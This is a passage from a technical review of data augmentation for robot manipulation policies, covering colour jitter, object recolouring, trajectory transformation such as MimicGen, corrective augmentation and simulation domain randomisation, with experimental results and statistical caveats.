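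A harder test used red and pink objects, which have similar hues and differ mainly in saturation and brightness, the properties that ChromaGuard varies. SmolVLA still succeeded most often with hue fixed, although varying saturation and brightness might have led it to confuse red and pink, as varying hue did with red and blue. Out of 40 attempts in ordinary light, it succeeded in 33 and grasped the wrong object in 3 with hue fixed, compared with 26 and 13 with plain training, and 20 and 15 with every property varied. The Wilson interval for the success rate with hue fixed (68% to 91%) lies just above the one with every property varied (35% to 65%) but overlaps the one with plain training (50% to 78%).

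One likely reason is that multiplying saturation preserves an order. If both objects become twice as vivid, the pink one is still the paler of the two, so a policy can learn that the paler object is the pink one. Hues have no such order because they lie on a circle. Still, under the spotlight, the hue-fixed version succeeded 29 times and failed 11 times, and every failure involved the wrong object.

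Further tests with the red and blue balls, at 40 attempts per variant, show which changes protected against the spotlight. Holding brightness fixed as well as hue lowered success under the spotlight to 60.0%, and success was only 67.5% even in ordinary light. Holding saturation fixed made almost no difference (87.5%). Shrinking the changes to the training software's default ranges, with hue still fixed, lowered success under the spotlight to 45.0%. No variant grasped the wrong ball in ordinary light.

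All these variants kept hue fixed, so the experiments compare no hue variation with the largest possible amount. They do not show whether the usual shift of 18 degrees does any harm. Red shifted by 18 degrees is still far from blue, but it may look orange, which would matter if the robot had to sort oranges from tomatoes.

Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues had found a similar effect in image recognition years earlier, in *Planckian Jitter* (2022). They trained networks to give altered copies of a photograph the same internal representation, then tested how well the representations identified flowers. Accuracy was 30.0% with standard colour jitter, which included random conversion to grey, 42.0% when only brightness and contrast varied, and 42.8% when the colour changes imitated real light sources, from warm lamps to bluish daylight.

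On a general set of everyday objects and animals, though, standard jitter did best, at 59.9% compared with 47.3% for realistic light. Strong hue changes force a network to learn shapes, because it can no longer match pictures by colour. The harm to flower recognition also depended on picture size. With larger pictures, standard jitter scored 93.2% and realistic light 90.3%, probably because the petal shapes were then clear enough. A robot choosing between two balls that differ only in colour cannot use shape to tell them apart.

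### Building the robustness into the network

Engineers can also avoid choosing ranges by designing a network whose output cannot change with brightness. In *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the network eight copies of each image, with brightness shifted by equal steps. The network applies the same filters to all eight and keeps only the strongest response at each place in the image. If the room darkens evenly by one step, the network receives the same eight copies in a different order, so the strongest responses and the robot's action stay the same. The copies differ only in brightness, so the network can still use hue and saturation.

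In the lighting tests of LIBERO-Plus, policies with this network averaged 70.2% success. An ordinary policy averaged 51.3% with colour jitter, 45.2% with the realistic light of Zini and colleagues, and 40.9% with no augmentation. On one of the three task sets, the researchers also trained an ordinary network on images augmented with the same brightness shifts. It reached 57.1%, compared with 71.7% for this network, and took about three times as long to train.

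Two of the three tasks on a real arm, moving a red beanbag to a tray and wiping a red mark off a whiteboard, required colour. Under normal light, a policy that saw only the shape of the scene, as a cloud of points, succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at each. With colour added to the points, it succeeded in 9 of 10, but only 3 and 4 under dim light from the side. The brightness-proof network succeeded in 8 and 7 under the dim light. With ten attempts each, these figures are rough. No policy in the real-arm tests was trained with colour augmentation, so they don't show whether the brightness-proof network beats jitter with fixed hue. The network's guarantee covers only even changes in brightness that leave no part of the image fully black or white, so it doesn't cover coloured light.

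### A model that was guessing from the start

π0.5 chose the ball at random in all three versions. With plain training it succeeded in 47.5% of attempts, and with all colour properties varied in 40.0%. The Wilson intervals, 37% to 58% and 30% to 51%, overlap widely. Fixing hue gave 51.3%. In that version every attempt ended with a ball in the gripper, 41 times the right one and 39 times the wrong one. Augmentation could not destroy a skill that the plain version lacked, so the result for π0.5 neither supports nor contradicts the one for SmolVLA. The lighting protection did carry over. With a single red ball under the spotlight, π0.5 succeeded 25.0% of the time with plain training and 77.5% with either kind of augmentation.

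Watanabe and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from the model's pretraining. *APT* (2026) provides some support for this, reporting that π0.5 sometimes confused a grape with an eggplant when their colours overlapped.

But pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, because another version of π0.5 does distinguish colours. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a version trained on simulated demonstrations. Asked for the red or the blue block in a scene that also had a green one, the policy touched the right block first in 69 of 80 attempts. In 40 pairs of attempts with the blocks in the same places but different instructions, it got both right in 29.

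Something in the ball experiment must therefore have contributed. One candidate is image size. The software shrank the camera images to 224 pixels across for π0.5 and 512 for SmolVLA, so a ball covered about a fifth as many pixels for π0.5 as for SmolVLA. The demonstrations or the length of training could also be responsible, and no experiment has separated these causes.

### Recolouring the object and rewriting the instruction

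*ReShoot*, published in September 2026 by Chiyoung Kim, Min Sung Choi and colleagues, can change an object's colour while keeping the instruction correct. A vision-language model describes a recorded demonstration, changes one feature of the description, such as the colour of a bowl, and rewrites the instruction to match. "Pick up the black bowl" becomes "pick up the red metal bowl". Software then reduces every recorded frame to its outlines, and a video generator uses the outlines and the new description to redraw the demonstration for both the fixed camera and the wrist camera. The outlines keep the objects and the arm roughly where they were, so the recorded actions still fit.

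In one experiment, a real arm learned four placement tasks in which colour was irrelevant, such as putting a slipper on a shelf, from 100 demonstrations in which every object was black. The researchers re-rendered each demonstration in seven other colours. With black objects, the policy trained only on the recordings succeeded in 21 of 40 attempts, and the one also trained on the recoloured copies succeeded in 23. With objects in red, blue, green, white and other colours, the first policy failed all 40 attempts and the second succeeded in 19 (47.5%, Wilson interval 33% to 63%).

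Hue jitter could not have produced these copies. Black has no hue, so rotating the image's hue leaves a black slipper black, and raising its brightness makes it dark grey at most. Jitter might still have helped by making the policy ignore colour, which would have done no harm in these tasks. Kim and colleagues did not test this. They argue that jitter changes global image statistics without regard to the task, and that a comparison centred on it would miss the purpose of their method. A comparison would still have shown whether the video generator was worth using here.

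In the other experiment, the task depended on colour. The researchers recorded 43 demonstrations of an arm putting a red cube on a tray, and re-rendered each with a blue cube and an instruction that named the blue cube. They then put both cubes on the table, a scene that neither policy had seen, and asked for the blue one. The policy trained only on the recordings succeeded in 0 of 21 attempts, and the policy also trained on the re-rendered copies succeeded in 9.

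The copies clearly changed the robot's behaviour, but the test is weak evidence that it chose by colour. Every training image contained a single cube, so a policy could fit all the data by reaching for whatever cube was there. In a separate test with only a red cube on the table, the policy with re-rendered copies succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts. If it picked a cube at random and then succeeded half the time, it would deliver the blue one in about a quarter of attempts, and 9 or more successes in 21 would occur in about 6% of such experiments. A test asking for the red cube with a blue one beside it would have helped settle this, but the researchers report none.

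Augmented copies that show both cubes would directly train the policy to choose between them. The video generator might struggle to add a second cube because it works from the outlines of the original scene. However, the researchers could have recorded the demonstrations with two cubes and swapped their colours. SmolVLA learned to choose correctly from this arrangement in the ball experiment when the colours kept their hue.

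### Why recolouring helped and hue jitter harmed

The difference is whether the instruction still matched the image. Hue jitter paired the instruction "pick the red ball" with images in which that ball was green, purple or blue. In the cube experiment, the instruction changed to match the cube. In the black-object experiment, the action did not depend on colour.

Rewriting instructions can also reduce success. In simulation, Kim and colleagues compared policies trained with and without re-rendered copies. On standard LIBERO tasks the scores were almost equal (96.5% with copies, 96.9% without), and across 2,395 altered scenes from LIBERO-Plus the copies raised success from 82.3% to 85.5%. Among the types of change, however, success fell most on altered instructions. The researchers attribute this to the rewritten sentences, which made the training language less like the benchmark's.

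The gains on LIBERO-Plus also came partly from unrequested changes. Success rose by 22.5 points with new camera viewpoints and by 12.1 points with sensor noise, probably because the generator redraws everything except the outlines. Success did not rise under new lighting, although the descriptions often mentioned different lighting, so re-rendering did not replace brightness variation in these tests. ChromaGuard does not replace re-rendering either, because it never shows the policy an object in a new hue. A robot trained on black cups that has to find a red one under a dim lamp may need both methods, with the instruction rewritten whenever it names a colour.

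## Moving objects and cameras, when the action must change too

When an engineer edits a recorded demonstration to put the cup in a new place, the recorded reach no longer leads to the cup, so the engineer also has to relabel the actions. Recolouring the cup doesn't require relabelling because the recorded reach is still correct.

Policies need this variety because they perform poorly at positions they have not seen. *DemoGen* (Xue, Deng et al., 2025) trained a policy in simulation to press a button, then tested it with the button in 441 places on an area of 30 by 40 cm. The policy succeeded only near the demonstrated positions, and the area around each position where it succeeded shrank when the button was a quarter of the size. Pretrained image networks improved the results on a harder task, fitting a peg into a socket, but the policy still needed demonstrations across the whole table.

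### Which changes need a new action

| Change | Is the recorded action still correct? | What the new action must do |
|---|---|---|
| The cup moves | No | Reach the new place with the same grip |
| An external camera moves | Yes | Nothing new |
| The wrist camera moves with the hand | No | Start from the hand's new position |
| The robot drifts off its path | Usually not | Lead back to the path |

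Moving an external camera changes the whole image but leaves the cup and the arm where they were, so the recorded action remains correct if it is defined relative to the robot rather than the image. The policy still has to recognise that the camera has moved, because the cup would also appear further left in the image if the cup itself had moved, and that would need a different action. The policy can distinguish the two cases only by using the rest of the image, such as the gripper or the table's edge. An edit that shifts only the cup's pixels therefore depicts a moved cup, even if the engineer meant to imitate a moved camera.

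A wrist camera is bolted to the hand, so a new viewpoint normally means that the hand is in a different position. If the hand was reaching for a cup, a recorded step of "2 cm forward" would then miss it. The same problem arises when the robot drifts off its path. If the actions are absolute target positions, the recorded target may still bring the hand back to the path, but relative steps must be corrected.

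Engineers can compute both the image and the movement instead of editing photographs. In *Improving Imitation Learning Efficiency for Manipulation through Geometric Prior Pretraining*, Iwakata, Motoda and colleagues (2026) built simple scenes from a plane, an object and a cube representing the robot's hand. They placed the object, hand and external camera at random, and a program calculated the hand's path from the object's position. Pretraining on these scenes raised success rates early in training for many of the robots and tasks they tested. It also avoids generating new data for each task, which augmentation usually requires.

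### When two cameras disagree

Many robot arms use one camera on the wrist and another beside the table. Editing each view separately is simple, but the table may then be oak in one view and marble in the other. Generating both views together avoids this but requires a more complicated model and more computation.

In *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained 896 small policies on seven simulated LIBERO tasks to test whether disagreement between camera views matters. They restored the simulator to each recorded state, changed the scene's appearance and rendered one camera's picture, then did the same for the other camera. The robot's movements and the recorded actions stayed the same. Each task had 15 demonstrations, and each augmented training set contained the originals plus four altered copies of each.

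Comparing a generator that edits both views together with one that edits them separately would not isolate the effect of disagreement, because the two would also differ in image quality and variety. Jiang and colleagues instead matched the marginals, which means that each camera, taken alone, shows the same changes equally often in both conditions. Only the pairing differs:

$$q_{\text{shared}}(a_A,a_B)=p(a_A)\,\mathbb{1}[a_A=a_B],\qquad q_{\text{separate}}(a_A,a_B)=p(a_A)\,p(a_B).$$

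Here $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the appearances shown to the external and wrist cameras, and $p$ is the probability of each appearance. Suppose the table is wood or steel with equal probability. With shared appearance, both cameras show wood half the time and steel the other half. With separate appearances, each of the four combinations occurs a quarter of the time. Each camera shows wood in half of the copies under both schemes, so any difference in success between them must come from how appearances are paired across the two views.

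The table gives the estimated drop in success rate, in percentage points, when views are mismatched. A negative value means that the policies did better with mismatched views. Each interval has a 90% probability of containing the true average under the researchers' statistical model.

| What differed between the two views | Cost | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Textures and lighting | −0.64 | −3.43 to 2.09 |
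| An irrelevant object, present in only one view | 0.00 | −2.53 to 2.55 |
| Colour of the object to be moved | −1.85 | −4.63 to 0.69 |
| Position of the object to be moved | 3.30 | 0.64 to 6.28 |

The average effects of mismatched appearance on performance are close to zero. The result for the irrelevant object is weaker evidence than the others, because the object was rarely visible to both cameras. The colour result may also depend on the policy's design. For a network that mixes the two views earlier, mismatched colours reduced performance by an estimated 2.19 points, although that interval also includes zero.

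For the position test, the researchers drew the target object 10 cm from its real place in both camera views, in one of two perpendicular directions, such as left or further away. Both cameras showed the same shift in the consistent version and different shifts in the contradictory one. Each camera showed each direction half the time in both versions, so the 3.30 points come from the contradiction alone.

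Even the consistent copies were invalid training data, because the recorded action still went to the object's real position. The average loss in success is hard to measure, because the reference policies, trained without displaced objects, came from an earlier batch, and retraining some of them changed their success rates by 5.7 points on average. But the losses were large on two tasks. Success at putting soup and sauce in a basket was 82.9% without displacement and 45.0% with consistent displacement. Success at putting cream cheese in a bowl was 88.6% without it and 60.7% with it. Retraining the reference policies changed success on these two tasks by only 5.0 and 7.5 points, so the difference between batches probably doesn't explain the losses.

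In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues took policies trained without displaced objects and shifted the target by 10 cm in the wrist view during use, without moving the object itself. Success fell by 33.3 points on average (90% interval 23.8 to 41.5). It fell from 82.1% to 2.1% on the soup and sauce task, but rose slightly, from 92.1% to 95.0%, on the task of moving a bowl from the stove to a plate, which suggests that this policy hardly used the wrist camera to find the bowl. The 33.3 points measure how much a policy relies on correct wrist images, whereas the 3.30 points measure the extra damage from contradictory training images when the images in use are correct.

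Augmentation itself also lowered success on one task. Varying textures and lighting in the same way for both cameras raised success under unfamiliar appearances by 10.0 points on average. The gain was 48.3 points for the soup and sauce, and close to zero for the cream cheese and for putting a wine bottle on a rack. But on the task of opening a drawer and putting a bowl inside, success fell by 11.4 points (interval 0.8 to 21.9). All ten augmentation recipes in the first batch scored between 47% and 60% on this task, against 65% without augmentation. The cause is unknown. All ten comparisons share one baseline of about 100 attempts, so a baseline that scored high by chance would produce the same pattern.

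These policies were small, trained from scratch on images 128 pixels wide, and never run on a real robot, so the results may not carry over to large pretrained models. The results cast doubt on one explanation for Augmentron's lead over RoboEngine, that Augmentron shows the same room in every camera view. Keeping the background the same from frame to frame may matter more, but Jiang and colleagues did not test this, since they kept each altered appearance fixed throughout a demonstration.

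### Carrying a recorded grip to a new place

When the cup moves, geometry can supply the new action. Near the cup, what the person demonstrates is a movement relative to the cup, so a program can move the whole movement along with it. Mandlekar, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *MimicGen*, used this idea to turn a few demonstrations into thousands, and later systems build on their method. The central formula is

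$$E'_t = O'\,O^{-1}E_t.$$

$E_t$ is the gripper's pose (its position and orientation) at step $t$ of the recording, and $E'_t$ is its pose in the new scene. $O$ and $O'$ are the object's old and new poses. Each pose is a 4 × 4 matrix that combines a rotation and a shift. Multiplying $E_t$ by $O^{-1}$ gives the gripper's pose relative to the object, and multiplying the result by $O'$ gives $E'_t$.

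For example, suppose a mug stands at (50, 20) on a table measured in centimetres, with its handle pointing along the first axis. The gripper grasps the handle at (56, 20), an offset of (6, 0) from the mug. In the new scene, the mug stands at (40, 35) and has turned 90 degrees anticlockwise. The offset turns with it and becomes (0, 6), so the gripper should go to (40, 41) and also turn 90 degrees anticlockwise. Adding only the mug's shift to the old gripper position would send the gripper to (46, 35), where there is no longer a handle.

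MimicGen cuts each demonstration into segments that each involve one object, such as gripping a mug and then hanging it on a rack. It transforms each segment to match that object's new pose, joins the segments with straight-line motions and runs the resulting trajectory. It adds only the runs that complete the task to the training data.

In simulation experiments with policies from 2023, Mandlekar and colleagues generated 1,000 demonstrations per task from ten recorded by a person. In one task, a robot threads a needle through a hole in a tripod. With the tripod in its original place, policies succeeded 19.3% of the time when trained on the ten recordings and 98.0% when trained on the generated demonstrations. Policies trained and tested on two wider ranges of positions succeeded 60.7% and 38.0% of the time.

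On several tasks, policies trained on 200 generated demonstrations usually performed about as well as policies trained on 200 recorded by a person. Each generated set came from only ten recordings by one person, so recording another 190 by hand would have added little on most of these tasks. Success rose considerably between 200 and 1,000 generated demonstrations but little between 1,000 and 5,000.

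Keeping only successful runs ensures the data is physically possible but also skews it. In one assembly task, more than 850 of the 1,000 runs came from three of the ten recordings, because the others rarely worked in new positions. Attempts often fail because the transformed grip lies where the arm can't easily reach, or because the straight line between segments passes through an obstacle.

The method also needs a person to list the segments and a program to locate each object. It assumes that the objects are rigid and similar in shape, and that the robot's movements depend on one object at a time. It would not suit placing a mug between two plates that have moved independently, because the mug's correct position depends on both.

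### The path between segments

The straight lines that join the segments are the method's weak point. No person demonstrated them, and the camera image contains little information about where they lead, because that depends on which recording the program chose.

On a real arm, policies trained on Mandlekar and colleagues' generated demonstrations stacked cubes in 36% of 50 attempts and operated a coffee machine in 14%, compared with 100% and about 90% in simulation. For safety, the real robot took 50 steps over each join instead of the 5 used in simulation. Lengthening the joins in simulation lowered success rates considerably in some cases. The real robot's policies also had much less training data, so the joins may explain only part of the gap.

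Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MinInter*, reduce the problem by choosing the recording more carefully. For each new scene, their program adapts all ten recordings and runs the one that needs the least joining. It measures the gap between two gripper poses as

$$\delta(E_1,E_2)=(1-w)\,\lVert p_1-p_2\rVert_2+w\,\lVert R_1^{-1}R_2-I\rVert_F,$$

where $p$ is a position, $R$ is a rotation matrix, $I$ is the identity matrix (no rotation) and $w$ is 0.5. The last term is zero if the two orientations are the same and exactly 2 if they differ by 90 degrees. If distances are in metres, a quarter turn therefore counts as much as a gap of two metres, which is far longer than most joins on a table. In practice, the rule probably favours recordings that need little turning of the hand.

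Wang and colleagues tested this on 26 variants of 12 MimicGen tasks, again generating 1,000 demonstrations for each. The share of generated runs that completed the task rose by 12.8 percentage points on average, and the success rate of the trained policies rose by 4.8 points. The policies improved on 16 variants, stayed the same on 5 and got worse on 5, by at most two points. The largest gain, on a task of fitting nuts over pegs, was from 53.3% to 74.0%.

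The baseline rates came from the 2023 paper, and each reported rate is the best of many checks during training, so differences of a few points mean little. Generating usable runs more often didn't always produce a better policy. In one variant of a task with a hammer and a drawer, the share of usable runs rose from 47.6% to 97.7%, but the policy already succeeded every time.

Another method, SkillGen, uses a planning program to replace the straight lines. On the four tasks where both SkillGen and MinInter had been tested, SkillGen's average gain over MimicGen was 3.8 points and MinInter's was 4.9. SkillGen did better on the hardest variant of a three-part assembly task, with a success rate of 42.0% compared with MinInter's 14.7%, but worse on the hardest variant of needle threading, with 34.0% compared with 54.0%.

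### Moving the objects in the data

MimicGen has to run every generated movement to record what the cameras see. On a real robot, this takes nearly as long as demonstrating the task by hand. DemoGen, by Xue and colleagues, computes the observations instead, using a point cloud, a set of points in space that a depth camera measures on the surfaces in front of it.

The program first separates the object's points from the gripper's, then moves each group as the new action requires. Each part of the demonstration in which the gripper handles an object moves as a whole, and a planning program computes new paths between these parts. Moving points in space is much easier than moving a cup in a photograph, where the cup's size and visible sides should change with its distance and angle.

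Each new demonstration takes about 0.01 seconds to generate. Policies trained on demonstrations generated from one human demonstration per task averaged 74.6% success across eight real tasks, with objects anywhere within the robot's reach.

Generating the movements is fast because the robot never performs them, but this also removes the success check. An unreachable grip or a slipping object would go unnoticed. Another problem is that a single depth camera measures only the surfaces that face it. If the program turns a mug by 90 degrees, the edited point cloud still contains points from the side that faced the camera in the recording, and none from the side that would now be visible.

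### Demonstrating how to recover

Demonstrations with cups in new places do little to reduce drift, because they still show only movements that go well. Corrective augmentation adds states slightly off the demonstrated path, together with actions that return the robot to it.

An early approach, *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017), had people demonstrate the corrections. A person steers the robot while a program adds random disturbances to the commands. The person has to keep correcting, and the policy trains on the person's commands, without the disturbances.

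The disturbances should resemble the errors that the policy will make. The researchers therefore trained a first policy on a few undisturbed demonstrations and compared its actions with the person's. For noise with a normal distribution, the covariance, which describes the noise's size in each direction, is

$$\hat\Sigma=\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\big(\hat\pi(x_t)-\pi^*(x_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(x_t)-\pi^*(x_t)\big)^{\top}.$$

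Here $\hat\pi(x_t)$ is the first policy's action in situation $x_t$, $\pi^*(x_t)$ is the person's, and $T$ is the number of steps. If the policy's commands are typically off by 1 cm sideways and 0.2 cm vertically, the noise is also five times as large sideways as vertically. Laskey and colleagues then multiplied $\hat\Sigma$ by 3, which makes the typical disturbance about 1.7 times as large, because they expected larger errors when the robot worked alone.

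Four people used the method to teach a robot to push objects aside and clear a path to a mustard bottle in a cupboard. Each policy learned from 40 demonstrations, ten of them without noise. The policies succeeded 79% of the time on average, compared with 49% for ordinary behavioural cloning. With $\hat\Sigma$ multiplied by 6, the average was 72%, perhaps because the stronger disturbances made it harder for people to demonstrate well. The method requires new demonstrations, so it can't improve an existing set of recordings on its own.

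*RESample* (Xue, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy itself to generate errors. It trains the policy on successful demonstrations, then runs it and looks for moments when the gripper is handling an object, such as grasping or placing it. From each of these moments, it samples several possible continuations. A second network, the coverage function, estimates how well the demonstrations cover each situation and action.

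A useful continuation starts in states that the demonstrations cover poorly and then returns to well-covered behaviour. The program scores each continuation once for leaving the demonstrated behaviour and once for returning to it, then chooses the continuation whose lower score is highest. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. A continuation that scores 0.9 for leaving and 0.1 for returning is probably a lasting failure, and one that scores 0.1 and 0.9 contains hardly any error. A continuation that scores 0.6 and 0.7 beats both. The two scores must share a scale for this to work. In the published formula, the leaving score is minus the average coverage. If coverage is always positive, the leaving score is negative and so always the lower one, and the returning score never affects the choice.

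Across four sets of LIBERO tasks, the success rate of a small policy rose from 77.0% to 89.0%. Two vision-language-action models improved less, from 93.1% to 94.8% and from 90.9% to 92.9%. Success rates improved most on the long tasks, where errors have more time to accumulate. The small policy's success rate on these tasks rose from 73.5% to 92.5%.

On four real tasks, the average success rate rose from 40.0% to 56.3%. Each task's rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 attempts per task. With that many attempts, the Wilson intervals for the two averages are 30% to 51% and 45% to 67%, so the real-world gain is uncertain.

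The coverage function's contribution is also unclear. On one set of LIBERO tasks, the small policy succeeded 68.5% of the time without extra data, 74.8% with ordinary runs of the policy added, 73.0% with random disturbances and 76.5% with the selected recoveries. Most of the gain came from adding runs of any kind. The main results report 89.0%, rather than 76.5%, for what appears to be the same policy on the same tasks with the selected recoveries, and this large difference is unexplained. The augmented policies also trained for longer than the original ones. Success was highest when recovery data made up 20% of the training set, and larger shares gave worse results.

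### Shifting the hand and its camera together

A program can also compute corrections directly from recordings if the camera is on the wrist. The method of Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SID*, pretends that the hand was slightly off its path. It moves the object's points to where the wrist camera would have seen them, leaves the gripper's points alone, and computes the new action as

$$a'_t=P_t^{-1}\,a_t\,P_{t+1}.$$

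The new action is $a_t + P_{t+1} - P_t$, where $a_t$ is the recorded movement from step $t$ to the next, and $P_t$ and $P_{t+1}$ are the artificial displacements of the hand at those steps. Suppose the recorded movement is 2 cm forward, and the hand is displaced 3 cm to the left at the first step and 1 cm to the left at the next. The new action is then 2 cm forward and 2 cm to the right. If the program draws the two displacements independently from a range centred on zero, the new action cancels the whole 3 cm on average, so the policy learns to return to the recorded path.

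Ma and colleagues change only the motion in which the gripper approaches an object. Once the gripper touches the object, a displaced gripper would hold it differently or miss it, and the formula can't predict what the object would do.

The augmentation covers only small displacements. For larger ones, software estimates the object's pose, and a separate network guides the hand to the point in the demonstrated approach where the view becomes familiar to the policy. The program also creates copies with large displacements, but uses them only to train the policy to recognise unfamiliar views. When the policy detects such a view during use, the robot returns to the guided approach.

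On six real tasks with 50 attempts each, the system succeeded 89.7% of the time from two demonstrations per task. Without the augmentation, it succeeded 3.7% of the time. π0.5, trained on 100 demonstrations per task, averaged 79% success when the objects stood in the area those demonstrations covered, but about 7% outside it.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of augmentation, because π0.5 had neither the pose-estimation software nor the augmented copies. A smaller experiment suggests that the pose estimates handle most changes in object position. The researchers replaced the guiding network with a simple program that repeatedly estimated the object's pose and steered the hand towards a demonstrated pose. The two versions each succeeded in 63 of 75 attempts. The augmentation probably helps by letting the policy tolerate the errors that remain after the approach.

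With the augmentation, more demonstrations helped only a little. A simpler version of the system, which could not return to the guided approach, succeeded in 60 of 75 attempts with 2 demonstrations per task, 62 with 10 and 66 with 50.

Performance fell, however, when the object's shape changed. The full system put the object it had trained on into a box in 22 of 25 attempts, but succeeded in only 17, 11 and 6 with three increasingly different objects. The method also depends on accurate pose estimates, which Ma and colleagues expect to be less reliable for transparent objects. A glass mug could therefore cause problems even in the same place as the ceramic one.

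## Which factors to vary when training in simulation

Engineers can safely vary any factor that a simulator models, because the simulator can compute a new correct action for each variation. They still have to choose which factors to vary, and experiments have given conflicting results about which help most on a real robot.

### Reality as one more variation

Domain randomisation took its present form in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017). Tobin and colleagues wanted a network trained only on simulated images to find objects in real camera images. They made every simulated scene look different instead of making the simulator realistic, and hoped that the real world would then appear to the network as "just another variation".

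The network estimated an object's coordinates from one camera image, and separate planning software moved the arm, so the network itself was not a policy. For every training image, the researchers randomly chose the objects' positions, up to ten irrelevant objects, the number and position of the lights, and the surface textures. Each texture was a plain colour, a gradient or a checkerboard, so a green-and-pink cube might stand on a blue table. They also moved the camera within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 cm and turned it by up to 6 degrees. They kept the table's height fixed so that the network did not have to estimate height from a single image.

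On 480 real photographs of eight simple shapes, the average error in the estimated coordinates was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. A robot that used these estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, often among clutter.

Tobin and colleagues also removed some variations one at a time. Without irrelevant objects in training, the error on photographs that contained them rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, but on photographs of a single object it rose only from 1.3 to 1.5 cm. Without camera variation, the error on single objects rose from 1.3 to 2.0 cm, although the real camera never moved during the tests. The researchers had matched the simulated camera to the real one by eye, so the real viewpoint was probably slightly unfamiliar to a network trained with a single camera position.

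Because textures were randomised, the network could recognise objects only by their shape and size. That worked for this task, but it would not suit a robot that has to choose between a red ball and a blue one.

### Five factors tested on real robots

Most later work varied many factors at once, which hid the contribution of each. In March 2026, Jin and colleagues published a comparison based on more than 10,000 attempts on real robots. They used five tasks for a two-armed robot: pressing a bell, putting a cup on a coaster, hitting a block with a hammer, stacking two bowls, and picking up two bottles. For each task and each choice of factors, they generated 100 simulated demonstrations and trained OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, on them without any real data.

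The five factors were the background textures, the lighting, irrelevant objects on the table, the camera position and the table height. The last two varied little, with the camera moving by up to 1 cm and the table by up to 3 cm in either direction.

The researchers tested each policy in an ordinary setting with a white background and familiar objects. They then made one change at a time: new tablecloths, coloured lights, two to eight irrelevant objects, or unfamiliar objects of the same kind. Each rate below comes from 260 real attempts, or 520 for the cup. The averages are calculated from the five rates.

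| What varied in simulation | Bell | Cup | Hammer | Bowls | Bottles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 26.2% | 1.5% | 7% |
| Irrelevant objects | 3.1% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 27.3% | 4.6% | 8% |
| Lighting | 12.3% | 8.6% | 4.6% | 31.5% | 7.3% | 13% |
| Background | 11.5% | 10.2% | 2.7% | 40.4% | 12.3% | 15% |
| Camera position | 23.5% | 17.5% | 4.6% | 42.3% | 16.2% | 21% |
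| Table height | 36.9% | 24.8% | 6.5% | 49.6% | 15.4% | 27% |
| All five | 49.7% | 41.0% | 11.5% | 63.1% | 23.8% | 38% |

Varying table height helped most on every task except the bottles, where varying camera position helped slightly more. Pooled over all 1,560 attempts per policy type, the Wilson intervals are 24% to 29% for height and 18% to 22% for the camera, so they do not overlap, though chance in training could also shift the results by a few points.

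The gains overlap: varying all five factors at once gained 31 percentage points, while the five separate gains add up to 48. Jin and colleagues also varied height and camera together with one appearance factor. The average was 34% with background, 31% with lighting and 28% with irrelevant objects. They did not test height and camera together without a third factor, so we can't tell whether the third factor added anything.

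Simulator tests under unfamiliar conditions ranked the five factors in the same order as the real tests, so an engineer could have ranked them without a robot. The engineer could not have predicted the real success rates, though. With all five factors varied, the policies hit the block with the hammer in 49% of simulated attempts and 11.5% of real ones.

### Why table height came first

Varying the table's height changes the correct action. If the table is 3 cm lower, the gripper has to reach 3 cm lower. The new demonstrations therefore contain new movements as well as new images, whereas varying the background changes only the images. Jin and colleagues suggest that variation that also changes the movement ties what the robot sees more closely to how it moves.

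However, their real tests did not deliberately change the table's height or the camera's position. The next table breaks the results down by test condition. The rates pool the published counts for all five tasks. Each rate covers 120 attempts in the ordinary setting and 360 in the others. The cup task has double weight because it had twice as many attempts.

| What varied in simulation | Ordinary setting | New tablecloth | Coloured light | Irrelevant objects | Unfamiliar objects |
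|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | 6% | 8% | 4% | 8% |
| Irrelevant objects | 13% | 6% | 9% | 9% | 7% |
| Lighting | 22% | 11% | 17% | 6% | 11% |
| Background | 23% | 17% | 17% | 8% | 14% |
| Camera position | 34% | 17% | 26% | 13% | 22% |
| Table height | 42% | 24% | 32% | 15% | 29% |
| All five | 51% | 38% | 45% | 25% | 41% |

In every test condition, policies trained with varied table heights did better than policies trained with the variation that matched the condition. For example, when the real table had irrelevant objects on it, they succeeded more often than policies trained with irrelevant objects. The largest gain came in the unmodified setting, so most of the benefit was not robustness to the tested changes.

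One possible cause is that a simulated robot cell never matches the real one exactly. If the real table is a centimetre lower than the simulated one, a policy trained at a single height encounters an unfamiliar scene in every attempt. The camera result in Tobin and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation. The other possible cause is that 100 demonstrations contain few different movements, and varying the height adds more. The comparison can't separate these causes. Measuring the mismatch between the simulated and real cells and repeating the experiment with several thousand demonstrations would each help.

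A separate experiment by Jin and colleagues supports the idea that the policies lacked varied movements. They trained a version of the model on unvaried demonstrations, and it succeeded in 5.6% of real attempts on average. After further training by reinforcement learning in the same unvaried simulator, the average rose to 33.4%, not far below the 38% from imitation with all five factors varied. Reinforcement learning takes the policy through many situations that the demonstrations do not contain. Varying the scene during reinforcement learning raised the average to 42.8%.

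### Changing the scene in every frame

In the experiments above, the simulator set each factor at the start of a demonstration and kept it fixed. Jin and colleagues also tried changing the background, lighting or camera position at every step. They kept table height and irrelevant objects fixed within each demonstration, because changing the table height partway through would ruin the movement.

Changing the camera position at every step raised the average real success rate from 21% to 27%, and changing the background raised it from 15% to 21%. Both changes helped on all five tasks. Changing the lighting raised the average by less than one percentage point.

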